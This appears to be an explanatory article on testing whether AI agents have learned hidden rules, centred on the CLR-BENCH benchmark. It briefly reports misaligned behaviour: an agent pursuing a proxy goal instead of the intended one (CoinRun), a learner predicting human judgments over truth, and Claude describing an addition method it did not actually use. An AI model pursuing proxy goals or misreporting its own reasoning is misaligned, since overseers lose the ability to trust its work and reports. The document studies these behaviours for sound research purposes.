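# How to test whether an AI agent has learned a hidden rule of its environment

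## What it means to learn a hidden rule

An AI agent is a program that acts, observes what follows and acts again. Its environment is whatever it acts on, such as a game board, a company's records or the open web. After each action, the environment returns feedback, which may be a new observation, a score, or only the word "accepted" or "rejected". Most current agents run on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. They often work in environments that nobody has explained to them in writing.

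A hidden rule is a pattern that determines the environment's outcomes and that the experimenter knows but never tells the agent. *The Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. The player has to clear a six-by-six board of coloured shapes by dropping the pieces into buckets at the four corners. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts each piece. For example, stars and triangles might go in one corner and squares in another. If the rule permits a move, the piece disappears. If not, the piece stays, and the player has to work out whether the move failed because of the piece's colour, shape or position, or because of the order of moves.

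In such small artificial worlds, unlike in realistic tasks, the experimenter wrote the rule and can compare what the agent learns against it. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that someone who trains a system to label photographs knows the right label for each picture but not what about the picture makes that label right, so they have nothing to compare the system's learning against. Suppose instead that the rule is that square pieces belong in the northwest corner, and squares appear in different positions in every game. The agent then has to learn that shape matters and position does not. A rising score shows that the agent has learned something useful, but it takes more work to find out whether it has learned the rule.

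### Four strings and the rules that fit them

For example, an environment might receive strings made of the letters a and b, and accept those with more a's than b's. An agent that hasn't been told this rule submits four strings. The environment accepts aaa and aba and rejects bbb and bab.

The agent may now have learned the true rule, but it may just as well have learned "starts with a" or "ends with a", since each of these gives the right answer on all four strings. These are rival rules, meaning other rules that fit everything the agent has seen so far. They rely on a surface regularity, which is a feature that goes with the right answer in the cases seen but does not determine it. Here the first letter is only one of several letters that count toward the answer, but it happened to point to the right answer every time.

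An agent can also answer correctly without learning any rule. Suppose it rejects every string by default and, after two corrections, records that aaa and aba are acceptable. It now answers all four strings correctly from an exception list, a record of individual corrected cases kept in place of the rule behind them. The list works when those strings repeat, but the agent would reject a new string such as aab by default, whether or not the rule allows it.

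Real agents do keep such lists. In *More Rules, Longer Lists?*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents record-counting tasks in which certain values do not count because they belong to an unstated category, such as the founding members of the airline group Star Alliance. An agent sees Lufthansa as the example, learns from feedback that Thai Airways belongs with it and ITA Airways does not, and is later tested on United Airlines. With the weaker of two language models, the agents' stored notes included the airline revealed by feedback, or its equivalent in other domains, in 75 to 98% of cases, but almost never the name of the category. With the stronger model, two of the same methods did learn from feedback alone, so list-keeping depends on the agent.

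More examples rule out some rival rules but never leave just one. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) takes up an old puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their sums all fit addition, but they also fit "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 in all other cases. For 68 and 57, addition yields 125 and quus yields 5, and nothing in the person's past sums favours one over the other. Similarly, no number of short strings can distinguish the rule "more a's than b's" from "more a's than b's, up to forty letters, and reject anything longer".

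Even flawless feedback does not guarantee that an agent learns the intended rule. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns to judge computer code from labels that are always correct. The agent may learn to predict whether the code is correct or whether a human engineer would call it correct. Both policies are optimal in training, but they give different answers on code that the engineer would misjudge.

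In practice, an experimenter worries about the rival rules that a learner is likely to pick up, which are sometimes surprising. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels (because the moons were smaller), or location (because stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left). It learned location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than guessing once the shapes moved.

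An agent that has learned a correlate of the rule behaves well until the correlation breaks, and until then its record may be indistinguishable from that of an agent that learned the rule. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used rewards to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Training may not correct such an error if it rarely includes situations that expose it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that when the cases separating the two goals are rare enough, an agent pursuing the wrong one can earn close to the best possible average reward.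 An agent can also rely on a false cue with little effect on its final score. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attached a meaningless tag to training questions that called for a web search. The trained agent then searched the web on 40.1% of school arithmetic problems that carried the tag, against 0.9% of the same problems without it. Its accuracy barely changed, at 83.0% and 84.4%.

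### Where the learning sits

An agent can hold what it has learned in its weights, in the text of the current session, or in a memory that it rewrites. The weights are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. The session text is everything in the model's input as it works, including its earlier actions and the feedback on them. The memory consists of notes, lists or saved procedures outside the model. The harness, the software around a model that supplies observations, memory and tools, stores them and feeds some back in later sessions.

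*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts this in a formula. A learner at stage n has weights θₙ and a stored state sₙ, and an update U turns these, together with new experience eₙ, into the next pair:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

When the weights stay fixed, as they do in most agents that improve with use, an update produces (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), so any lasting change is in the stored state. The session text is part of the experience, and it is lost when the session closes unless an update carries it over.

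Researchers disagree about how much this difference matters. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, compare an agent with a rewritten memory to a person who records a lesson in a diary and has it only when they look it up. Without the notes, the model is exactly what it was before practice. They think it is a category error to say that such an agent has internalised anything. But they grant that a model with fixed weights can infer an abstract rule from text or carry one out, so the model and its notes together may well apply the rule to new cases. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) warns of another problem with notes. As they accumulate, stale entries come to dominate what the harness retrieves, and a correct rule can be in the store without reaching the model when it is needed.

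What to freeze and what to reset in a test depends on where the agent stores what it learned. In the four-string example, if the agent worked out its answer from strings and verdicts earlier in the same session, starting a new session erases that learning, and a capable agent will appear not to have learned the rule. If it wrote "accept when the string starts with a" in a notebook, the rule remains available until the notebook is cleared. If training changed the weights, neither step removes the learning. An experimenter can just as easily make the opposite mistake by trying to test the weights without clearing the notebook, and may end up testing what the notebook contains.

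The agent must also not learn from the test itself. If it still receives verdicts or edits its notes during the test, its score may partly reflect what it learned from the test cases. Training therefore has to stop during the test, and every test case should start from the same copy of the session text, with no verdicts added. For an agent that rewrites its memory, *EvoDisco* (2026) lets the agent read its notes but not change them. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) describes a way to track progress over time, in which the experimenters copy the stored memory at each checkpoint and test the copy, so that the agent can keep learning with the original.

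A score after practice is hard to interpret without a baseline. The usual baseline is a frozen agent, which is the same agent prevented from learning. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the agent both with its memory and with its memory reset, using the same underlying model and identical tools, context, retrieval and computing budgets. Otherwise, a gain that looks like learning may come from a longer prompt or a few extra attempts.

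### What would count as having learned it

Correct behaviour on new cases is the most natural standard. It is usually what people want a learned rule for, and testing it requires neither language nor access to the agent's internals. Mathew and colleagues note that each correct answer to a three-option question triples the odds that the subject understands the rule rather than choosing at random, so ten in a row would multiply those odds by 59,049. But this calculation compares the true rule only with random choice. If a rival rule gives the same answers to those ten questions, they don't change the odds between the two rules. For example, accepting aabaa doesn't show that an agent is counting letters, because a different rule could also accept it.

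The result of a test can therefore depend heavily on which new cases the experimenter picks. In *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, Xu (2026) trained two versions of a small language model on invented rules for a fictional battery, each with a different kind of training text. Both versions scored 87.5% on questions with unfamiliar numbers. On questions that required applying the same rule twice in a row, one scored 58.3% and the other 23.6%. Testing only with unfamiliar numbers would have missed this difference. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a set of unfamiliar games for agents, also warns that "a high score alone does not establish every hidden rule."

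A correct statement of the rule solves part of this problem. "More a's than b's" gives an answer for strings of every length, and a reader can see immediately that it is a different rule from "starts with a". Producing a statement or program equivalent to the hidden rule is called rule recovery. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) had seven people and six language models use old accounts to work out the rules of a text game, such as which weapon defeats which guardian, and scored their play and their stated rules separately. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.85 for the humans and 0.54 for the models. The human sample is tiny, but some models played reasonably well while stating almost nothing correct about the rule. On one of the eight tasks, the models' success tracked the chance of picking the right item by copying one they had already seen.

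An agent can also identify a rule correctly and still fail the task. In the tests for *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark of computer and robot tasks, the model GPT-6 Astra answered a multiple-choice question about the rule before acting. It chose the right rule in 97.3% of the computer tasks but succeeded in 57.7% of the matching runs. For the robot tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%. Choosing a rule from a list is easier than formulating one, and a robot can fail for reasons unrelated to rules. But the success rate after a wrong answer was 6% or less, which suggests that success in these tasks almost always required knowing the rule, though knowing it was far from enough.

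The most demanding standard is that the agent has an internal mechanism that computes the rule. Agents that produce similar outputs in tests can be computing different things, and so may behave differently on cases nobody has tried. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately even for solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational forces on those planets. Its answers were wrong and implied a different law of gravity for each slice of the data. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the design of such networks and found that what a network computed depended on how much of the past it could use. A network given a long stretch of orbit fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, while one restricted to the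 last few positions computed forces. It is hard to check for such mechanisms directly. Vafa and colleagues chose to study how their network learned new tasks partly because the insides of large models are hard to read, and what one reads there may not match how the model behaves on new data.

A model can meet one standard for having learned a rule without clearly meeting another. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the computation inside Claude as it added 36 and 59. Claude correctly answered 95 and, when asked how, described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is valid, but it isn't the one Claude had used. Inside the model, one path estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out the last digit, and the model combined their results. Claude can therefore add and state a correct procedure for adding, but it is harder to say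 whether its internal process counts as computing addition. Anthropic also cautions that, even on short prompts, its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes.

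## One complete experiment, from first check to verdict

The airline task in which agents kept lists of corrected names belongs to CLR-BENCH, short for Curriculum of Latent Rules Benchmark. Qiu and colleagues designed it to distinguish agents that infer a rule from agents that only write down corrections. It contains 80 hidden rules, and this section follows one from start to finish to show how the parts of such an experiment fit together.

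The agent receives a company's records of departments, employees, expense claims and flight segments, and has to write a program that counts the segments for each department. According to its instructions, segments in "review queue B8" do not count, Lufthansa is in that queue, and a label like B8 stands for a real-world category, which the instructions do not name. Here B8 means the founding members of Star Alliance, which Lufthansa, Thai Airways, United Airlines, Air Canada and Scandinavian Airlines launched in 1997. The agent also gets a short description of every airline that can appear in the records, such as "Airline based in Italy" for ITA Airways. These descriptions contain no clues about alliances, so the agent has to remember which airlines founded Star Alliance.

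### Four checks before practice

The researchers first test each candidate rule on GPT-6-Luna, the model that will run the agents. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) places Luna in the lower tier of OpenAI's range and GPT-6-Sol, which the researchers also use, in the middle. A rule enters the benchmark only if it passes four checks, which the researchers call probes.

The Known probe checks that the model knows the category. The researchers show it the airlines with their descriptions, one round of feedback, and a written hint, called the lesson, about how the labels work. The model must name the grouping and mark which airlines belong to it. To pass, it must judge at least 80% of the airlines correctly on average, and at least 60% whichever founder the feedback reveals. Without this check, an agent might fail the test simply because it had never learned who founded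 Star Alliance.

The Hidden probe is an ignorance check, run before learning to show that the agent neither knows nor readily guesses the rule. The model sees only the label and the example, Lufthansa, and the researchers reject the rule if the model identifies the category. They choose examples that belong to at least two other published lists (6.5 on average) to make guessing harder. Lufthansa, for instance, also belongs to another hidden category in the benchmark, airlines of NATO countries.

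In the Learnable probe, the model gets the practice feedback without the lesson and must assign between one-sixth and two-thirds of the remaining members to the category. This excludes rules on which feedback barely helps the model and rules it learns too easily. The Solvable probe adds the lesson and requires the model to judge at least 80% of the airlines not mentioned in the feedback correctly. If the model fails this probe, the cause is probably too little evidence rather than the learning method.

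### Practice that a list can pass

During the practice phase, the agent receives feedback and may learn. Its program must return the largest total of any department. The agent may submit up to three programs, and each runs on a public example and three hidden sets of records. One hidden set moves Lufthansa to different records, another adds Thai Airways, and the last adds both Thai Airways and ITA Airways. The first program usually fails because the agent has not yet been told that Thai Airways belongs to B8. The feedback then states that Thai Airways belongs to B8, like Lufthansa, and that ITA Airways does not. The agent updates its memory after every attempt, and practice ends when a program passes or the three attempts run out.

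An agent could now write either "the founding members of Star Alliance" or "Lufthansa and Thai Airways" in its memory. Both notes lead to a program that passes practice, because the practice records never include another founder.

In the test phase, the agent's program returns the sum of the department totals instead of the largest one. It runs on five new sets of records, with no further feedback. Four of them contain Lufthansa but no other founder. The fifth contains two founders, Lufthansa and United Airlines, and seven airlines that do not belong to B8. This fifth set is a diagnostic case, which means that the hidden rule and a rival rule give different answers on it. To get it right, the program normally has to leave out both founders and count all seven other airlines. Two opposite mistakes could cancel out in the sum, so the researchers also add each airline on its own and record whether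 the program counts it.

GEPA, one of the learning methods, repeatedly rewrites the agent's standing instructions. It copied the practice request into them, so when the tests asked for the sum instead of the largest total, its programs still returned the largest total in 137 of 160 tests. Its average score was 6.8%. The researchers then added a note telling GEPA to keep the output format out of the instructions, and all its scores below come from that version.

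Each rule belongs to a chain of four levels, and each level adds a rule while keeping the earlier ones in force. In this chain, the later rules concern airports in OPEC countries, currencies of the BRICS countries and airlines of NATO countries. Level k has k diagnostic cases, one for each rule, and 5 − k ordinary ones. An agent that applies every rule only to the example in its instructions therefore scores (5 − k)/5, or 80, 60, 40 and 20% over the four levels. An agent that adds Thai Airways to its list gets the same scores, because Thai Airways does not appear in the test. The frozen agent scored 80, 57, 34 and 20%, close to this designed floor.

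Under this design, a list-keeper's scores should therefore fall from level to level, so a decline alone does not mean that the agent is forgetting. The share of diagnostic cases solved is easier to interpret. The 20 chains contain 400 test inputs, 200 of them diagnostic, and the frozen agent solved none of those 200.

### Scores with two models

Qiu and colleagues tested six published methods that rewrite a stored memory and leave the model's weights unchanged. The two most relevant here are ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet. ACE, from *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), keeps an itemised playbook and adds or edits single entries. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) has the model revise a compact collection of tips and code after each attempt. As a comparison without any memory method, Qiu and colleagues also gave the model the raw history,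 meaning all earlier practice programs and the feedback on them.

| | Luna: all test inputs | Luna: diagnostic cases | Sol: all test inputs | Sol: diagnostic cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | 47.8% | 0% | 32.5% | 1% |
| Raw history | 52.3% | 13% | 70.3% | 49% |
| ACE | 52.5% | 8% | 78.3% | 59% |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet | 52.8% | 8% | 78.5% | 60% |

With Luna, ACE passed 95% of the practice levels but solved only 8% of the diagnostic cases, or about 16 out of 200. Its programs excluded the member revealed in practice 92.5% of the time and the unseen members only 12.2% of the time, which is the pattern an exception list produces. Simply rereading the raw history worked slightly better. Those programs excluded 20% of the unseen members, but they also excluded more airlines that should have counted.

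Sol made the missing inference in most cases, with the same methods and the same kind of feedback. The overall scores overstate how much it gained from practice, because its frozen agent scored below the floor. That agent guessed at categories such as "airlines based in European countries" and dropped airlines that belonged in the count. But Sol solved only 1% of the diagnostic cases without feedback, so the 59% and 60% it solved afterwards must come largely from learning. There is also little sign that Sol already knew the answers. Only one of its 80 frozen level scores was above the floor, and for three other models the number was between zero and four.

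Suzgun and colleagues had already found that smaller models gain less from their method, because they produce few correct solutions and fill the memory with flawed ones. Luna's notes about Thai Airways, by contrast, were true but too narrow to help with United Airlines.

The other methods fared badly for reasons that often had little to do with rules. The practice reward is all-or-nothing: a program passes every input or it fails. *Training-Free GRPO*, the short name of the method in *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), has the model make several attempts at the same task and compare them. It adapts a training method that gives attempt i, with reward rᵢ, an advantage of

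Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r stands for the rewards of the whole group. If every attempt earns the same reward, no attempt has an advantage and there is nothing to learn from. The memory version therefore writes down a lesson only when a group contains "both clear winners and losers". In CLR-BENCH it made four attempts at a time and never passed a practice level, so its memory stayed empty, and an agent with an empty memory had no way of knowing about Thai Airways on the next attempt either.

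*EvoSkill* (Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. It keeps a new skill only if the skill raises the score on a separate set of questions. In the paper's own experiments, a skill could qualify by fixing one question among many. Here the practice score is either pass or fail, so a partial improvement doesn't raise it, and with Luna the method accepted no skill on 9 of the 20 chains. A third of its proposals were also malformed, so the scoring is only part of the cause. ReasoningBank, which retrieves general strategies from past attempts, had the opposite problem. It advised the agent to infer the full category behind an example, and the agent then dropped almost half of the values it should have counted.

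### What the agents wrote down

Luna's memories contain the lists themselves. After the first level of the airline chain, ACE's playbook named Lufthansa and Thai Airways as confirmed members and ITA Airways as a non-member. It also included the advice to "Apply membership by the exact airline value, not by name similarity." This advice is sensible for passing practice, but following it means not generalising.

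Qiu and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna classify 1,280 such memories by what they contained about the newest label. They gave the classifier the hidden category and the practice evidence but no test results, so those results could not influence its classifications. Of the memories that ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet wrote with Luna, 91% held only the values seen in practice or nothing usable about the label, while 6% named the category or listed its members. With Sol, 58% named the category or listed its members.

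The quality of the programs also varied with what the notes contained. When a memory named the category or listed its members, the program left out 89% of the unseen members and kept 93% of the non-members. When the memory held only the values seen in practice, the program left out 9% of the unseen members. Difficulty alone could explain this difference, since an easy category might produce both good notes and good programs. But the researchers also supplied the category names, together with the feedback, during the memory update. The supplied text is a rule card, a written statement of the true rule given to the agent as a control condition. With Luna, ACE then solved 52% of the diagnostic cases and Dynamic Cheatsheet solved 57%, up from 8%.

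So Luna mostly lacked the name of the category, but the name alone was not enough. When the researchers gave Luna the category names and no feedback, it solved 40% of the diagnostic cases and kept only 58% of the non-members, so it was still misjudging where the category's boundary lay. The rule card results also show that 100% is too high a ceiling for judging Luna's 8%, because even an agent given the rule gets little more than half of these cases right.

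This is partly because a diagnostic case requires nine correct judgments at once, which makes it much stricter than the probes. If a model judged each airline correctly 80% of the time, the level the Known probe requires, and its errors were independent, it would get all nine right only about 13% of the time.

### Telling the agent how the labels work

Luna's agents knew from their instructions that B8 stood for a category. The lesson added the convention that each label stands for a well-known named grouping that includes the confirmed members and excludes the rejected one. It also described a procedure in which the agent writes down the grouping's name and then goes through every airline in turn. It did not mention Star Alliance or any other category.

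With the lesson in their update step, ACE, GEPA and Dynamic Cheatsheet reached overall scores of 66.0 to 68.3% with Luna, gains of 14.5 to 16.5 points, and solved 39 to 46% of the diagnostic cases. The lesson's heading called it verified and correct, which might have made the agents unusually likely to follow it. The researchers therefore tested its two halves separately under neutral headings: the procedure, which said to find a category and apply it everywhere, and the convention, which said what kind of category to look for. The procedure alone left both ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet at 55.0%, while the convention alone raised them to 71.5% and 65.8%, so Luna evidently needed only the convention.

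The agents could also reuse that knowledge. When they received the convention only at the first level, ACE still scored 75%, 58% and 39% at the next three, compared with 64%, 44% and 23% without any hint. Where the effect faded, the agents fell back on visible attributes, such as "airports in Africa" for airports in OPEC countries. With Sol, the full lesson added only 3.0 points for ACE and 5.5 for Dynamic Cheatsheet, presumably because Sol had mostly guessed the convention already.

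Dynamic Cheatsheet was the one exception. It scored only 53.8% when it received the whole lesson under the neutral heading, less than with the convention alone. The method rewrites its whole memory, and 69% of the resulting memories no longer mentioned the label. An agent can therefore infer a rule and lose it before the test. Zhang and colleagues had already seen notes disappear from this method's memory on different tasks. In one update, the memory shrank from 18,282 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to 122, and accuracy dropped from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the model achieved with no memory.

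### When the list stops working

An agent that has seen two members and one non-member might keep a list out of caution. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to remove this reason for keeping a list with a condition they call rewarded practice. From the second attempt on, the hidden practice records also include another founder, so a list of Lufthansa and Thai Airways fails while the category passes. One founder remains unseen until the test.

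Luna's agents responded by making the list longer. With ACE, they left out the newly revealed member 93.5% of the time, but the still-unseen member only 9.5% of the time, compared with 12.0% under standard practice. The rate for the unseen member also hardly changed with GEPA (4.0%) or Dynamic Cheatsheet (14.0%). With the raw history, however, it rose from 19.5% to 42.0%. Luna could evidently learn something from the failure of its list that the methods' summaries seem to have lost.

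The condition is weaker than its name suggests because an agent can still pass by adding the extra founder to its list. The second attempt reveals that founder, and the third uses the same one. An agent that infers the category can pass one attempt sooner, which is a small advantage for methods like ACE that update after every attempt regardless of the score. Introducing new founders throughout the practice phase would make it harder to pass with a list.

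### How far the design can be trusted

The most important limit of CLR-BENCH is that the model already knows every category in it, as the Known probe requires. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can recognise which familiar category explains its corrections, not whether it can work out a rule that nobody has written down. An agent could do well here and still fail at the bucket game, where a rule may depend on the order of moves and no published list helps. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that success depends on linking feedback to what the model knows about the world. They have a reasonable defence, since organisations publish many of the categories used in office work, and an agent that had never heard of Star Alliance could not have applied the rule to United Airlines.

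It is less clear that the evidence determines the right answer. Evidence that includes Lufthansa and Thai Airways but excludes ITA Airways also fits "these two airlines only". The researchers claim only that the evidence singles out one grouping from their library of lists, once the agent reads labels as named groupings. Even then, which groupings fit depends on what information the agent has. ITA Airways joined Star Alliance in April 2026. If the agent has this information, the feedback rules out the alliance as a whole and leaves its founders. With older information, both groupings fit, and the lesson's advice to choose the best-known one leads to the wrong answer. After the lesson, ACE's memory recorded B8 as "Star Alliance".

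Sol's results are the best reply to this objection. Nobody told Sol the convention, and its agents still solved most of the diagnostic cases, so reading a label as a named grouping is at least a natural guess. That makes Luna's list a poor way to handle a label that the instructions describe as a category, though not a mistake in logic.

The comparison between the two models is also uneven. The researchers selected the rules with Luna, using the Learnable probe to discard any that it learned too easily from feedback. This selection accounts for some of Luna's weakness, and the researchers note that they calibrated the difficulty on that model. But it can't explain all of it, because when they gave Luna the same feedback in a single prompt, it assigned 44% of the unseen members to the right category, several times the share its agents got right after practising with ACE.

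Finally, the researchers ran each condition only once per chain. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks and found that an agent's best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. ACE, GEPA and Dynamic Cheatsheet gained about that much with Luna (1.8 to 5.0 points), so those gains may be partly noise. But Qiu and colleagues averaged over 20 chains, and the lesson helped ACE in 8 of the 10 subject areas and Dynamic Cheatsheet in 9, which is hard to explain by luck. The jump from 8% of diagnostic cases with Luna to 59% with Sol is also far too large to be luck. It is less clear whether luck could explain Sol's advantage with ACE over the raw history (78.3% against 70.3%), so repeated runs would be worthwhile there.

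## Choosing the rule and the examples the agent learns from

Qiu and colleagues anticipated that agents might keep a list, so they included United Airlines in the test to catch those that did. Anyone designing a new task likewise has to list every rival rule that an agent might plausibly learn, then find examples on which each rival gives a different answer from the hidden rule. This is much harder for some hidden rules than for others, so it is worth doing before settling on one.

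### Eight strings

The game with a's and b's is small enough to work through completely. It has eight three-letter strings, and the hidden rule accepts those with more a's than b's.

| String | More a's than b's | Starts with a | Ends with a |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | accept | accept | accept |
| aab | accept | accept | reject |
| aba | accept | accept | accept |
| baa | accept | reject | accept |
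| abb | reject | accept | reject |
| bab | reject | reject | reject |
| bba | reject | reject | accept |
| bbb | reject | reject | reject |

"Starts with a" and "ends with a" each agree with the hidden rule on six of the eight strings. The first is wrong on baa and abb, and the second is wrong on aab and bba. The agent's four starting examples, aaa, aba, bab and bbb, are exactly the strings on which all three rules agree. Two more examples are enough to rule out "starts with a" and "ends with a", because the environment accepts baa, which doesn't start with a, and aab, which doesn't end with a.

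But "starts or ends with a" still fits all six examples. This rival is too broad because it accepts every three-letter string that the hidden rule accepts, plus abb and bba. No accepted string of that length can eliminate it, so the agent has to see abb or bba rejected. The rival "starts and ends with a" is too narrow. It accepts only aaa and aba, which the hidden rule also accepts, so only an accepted string can eliminate it. Adding aab, which the environment accepts, and abb, which it rejects, would have been better than adding aab and baa, because it would have eliminated all four of these rivals instead of three.

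Some rival rules fit every example the environment can produce. "At least two a's" gives the right answer on all eight strings, so the experimenter needs a longer string, such as aabb, to distinguish it from the hidden rule. If the environment never contains longer strings, the two rules are equivalent in practice, and it would be unfair to mark an agent down for answering "at least two a's".

The hidden rule can also allow too many right answers to make a good test. Pulick and colleagues' bucket game lets an experimenter change one feature of the rule without changing the board or the goal. One of their sample rules requires the player to alternate between the two bottom buckets and the two top ones, and another requires the player to alternate between the bottom-left bucket and the top-right one. If the first rule is in force, an agent that has learned only the second will still clear every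 board without a rejection, so you can't tell from its score that it has missed half of what the rule allows. The experimenter can avoid this by choosing a rule that allows only one right answer in each case, or by asking the agent whether a piece may also go into one of the other buckets.

The choice of boards matters as much as the choice of rule. If every square piece during practice is red, "red pieces go northwest" fits as well as "squares go northwest", and one blue square is enough to tell the two rules apart. In the game, the experimenter can place the pieces by hand, which guarantees that a blue square appears, or have the software generate boards at random, which makes one likely if there are enough boards.

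### Keeping track of the rules that remain

The version space, an idea the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out in 1982, is the set of rules that fit every example so far. The learner starts with a set of candidate rules and removes those that misclassify an example. If it can order the rules from narrow to broad, it needs to store only the narrowest and broadest rules that still fit, since any rule between two that fit must also fit.

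In the string game, suppose that every way of sorting the eight strings into accepted and rejected is a candidate rule. There are 2⁸, or 256, candidates, and 2⁴, or 16, of them fit the four starting examples. The narrowest accepts only aaa and aba. An agent could match it by learning "starts and ends with a" or by rejecting every string except those on a list of exceptions. The broadest candidate, "starts or ends with a", rejects only bab and bbb. The narrowest and broadest disagree on aab, baa, abb and bba, so the experimenter should pick the next example from these four strings.

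Elimination alone, however, does not help the learner classify a new string. Of the 16 remaining candidates, eight accept aab and eight reject it, and they split evenly on every other unseen string too. A learner that treated all the candidates alike could only guess. The textbook section *7.6 Limitations* concludes more generally that nobody can learn from data without a bias, meaning a preference among hypotheses that does not come from the data. An agent can therefore learn a hidden rule from a few examples only if it already favours rules of that kind.

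Realistic tasks have too many candidate rules to write out by hand, but a language model can suggest some. *HypoSpace* (2025) measured how well this works. Chen, Lin and colleagues built puzzles for which a program can list every hypothesis that fits the observations, and asked models for many proposals, usually as many as there were valid answers. One puzzle gives a top-down view of stacked blocks and asks for arrangements that would produce it. If the view shows four occupied squares and each stack can be one to three blocks high, there are 3⁴, or 81, answers.

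The models often proposed valid hypotheses, but as the number of valid answers grew they repeated themselves more and covered less of the set. Chen and colleagues explain this with a simple bound. Suppose a model has K favourite hypotheses, which together take up a share α of its probability. The expected number of different valid hypotheses after N independent proposals is then at most

K + N(1 − α)

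If five favourite hypotheses take up 99% of a model's probability, a hundred proposals will contain at most six different hypotheses on average. Asking again is therefore a poor way to find more rival hypotheses. Changing the sampling method helped somewhat. The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may well do better, but the same limit applies to any source that strongly favours a few hypotheses, including a person. A program should enumerate the rival hypotheses where it can.

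Another of their puzzles has possible answers that no observation can tell apart. The model has to work out which parts of a system influence which others, but it learns only what changes, directly or indirectly, when someone disturbs one part. If A influences B and B influences C, then disturbing A changes both. Adding a direct link from A to C would not change any of these results. To test whether an agent has found that link, an experimenter has to allow a different kind of experiment, such as holding B fixed while disturbing A.

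### What random examples add

Examples can also favour one rule that fits them over another, depending on how the experimenter picked them. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), Tenenbaum showed eight people a few numbers that fit a hidden concept and asked how likely other numbers were to fit it. All the numbers were under 100. When the examples were 16, 8, 2 and 64, people rated nearly every other number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't, even though the examples also fit the broader rule "even numbers".

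Tenenbaum explains this preference with the size principle. Suppose the examples are random draws from the numbers that the concept accepts. If a rule h accepts |h| numbers, the probability of drawing a particular set X of n examples is

p(X | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ

as long as h accepts all of them, and zero otherwise. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and fifty even numbers up to 100. Four random examples that fit both rules therefore favour the powers of two by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. Put less formally, if the concept were "even numbers", it would be a remarkable coincidence that all four draws were powers of two.

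The calculation also gives a rough idea of how many examples an agent needs. One example favours the powers of two by only about 8 to 1, and people who saw only the number 16 spread their ratings much more evenly. When two rules are closer in size, the evidence builds up more slowly. Tenenbaum also used 60, 80, 10 and 30, which fit both "multiples of ten" and "multiples of five". Only twice as many numbers fit the second rule, so four examples favour the first by 16 to 1, and it would take seven to pass 100 to 1.

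Examples drawn at random from the accepted cases count against rules that are too broad, even if the experimenter shows no rejected cases. But most agent experiments don't draw examples this way. When the agent chooses a string and the environment returns a verdict, every rule that fits the verdict would have produced it with certainty, so accepted strings such as aaa and aba don't favor a narrow rule over a broad one that also accepts them. If the experimenter chooses the strings, what the agent can infer depends on how they were chosen, and an agent that wrongly assumes a random draw will settle on too narrow a rule. The design should therefore specify how the examples are chosen, and the agent's instructions should state the method if the agent is supposed to rely on it.

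### Automating the checks

In *WITNESS*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work. In their games, the agent draws a path across a grid from a start cell to a goal cell, and hidden rules determine which paths count as solutions. A rule might require the path to pass through certain marked points. Their pipeline, WitnessForge, takes an idea for a rule in plain language and produces a finished game with a series of levels. It uses a program that lists every path from start to goal that never crosses itself, then picks out those that satisfy the rule, so the designers know every solution on each board.

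WitnessForge first checks that the software implements the rule the designers meant. It generates two implementations independently from the same written specification and compares their verdicts on all the paths of a set of test boards. If they disagree, it uses the disputed paths to revise them, and it discards the rule if they still disagree after four rounds. This is a good way to find programming errors and ambiguous wording. A mistake in the specification itself could still get through, because both implementations would share it.

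The pipeline then removes the rule and checks whether the boards gain any solutions. If they don't, the rule excludes no solutions on those boards, and an agent could solve them all without knowing the rule. WitnessForge also discards rules that amount to checking the path's length, and compares each new rule with those already in its archive.

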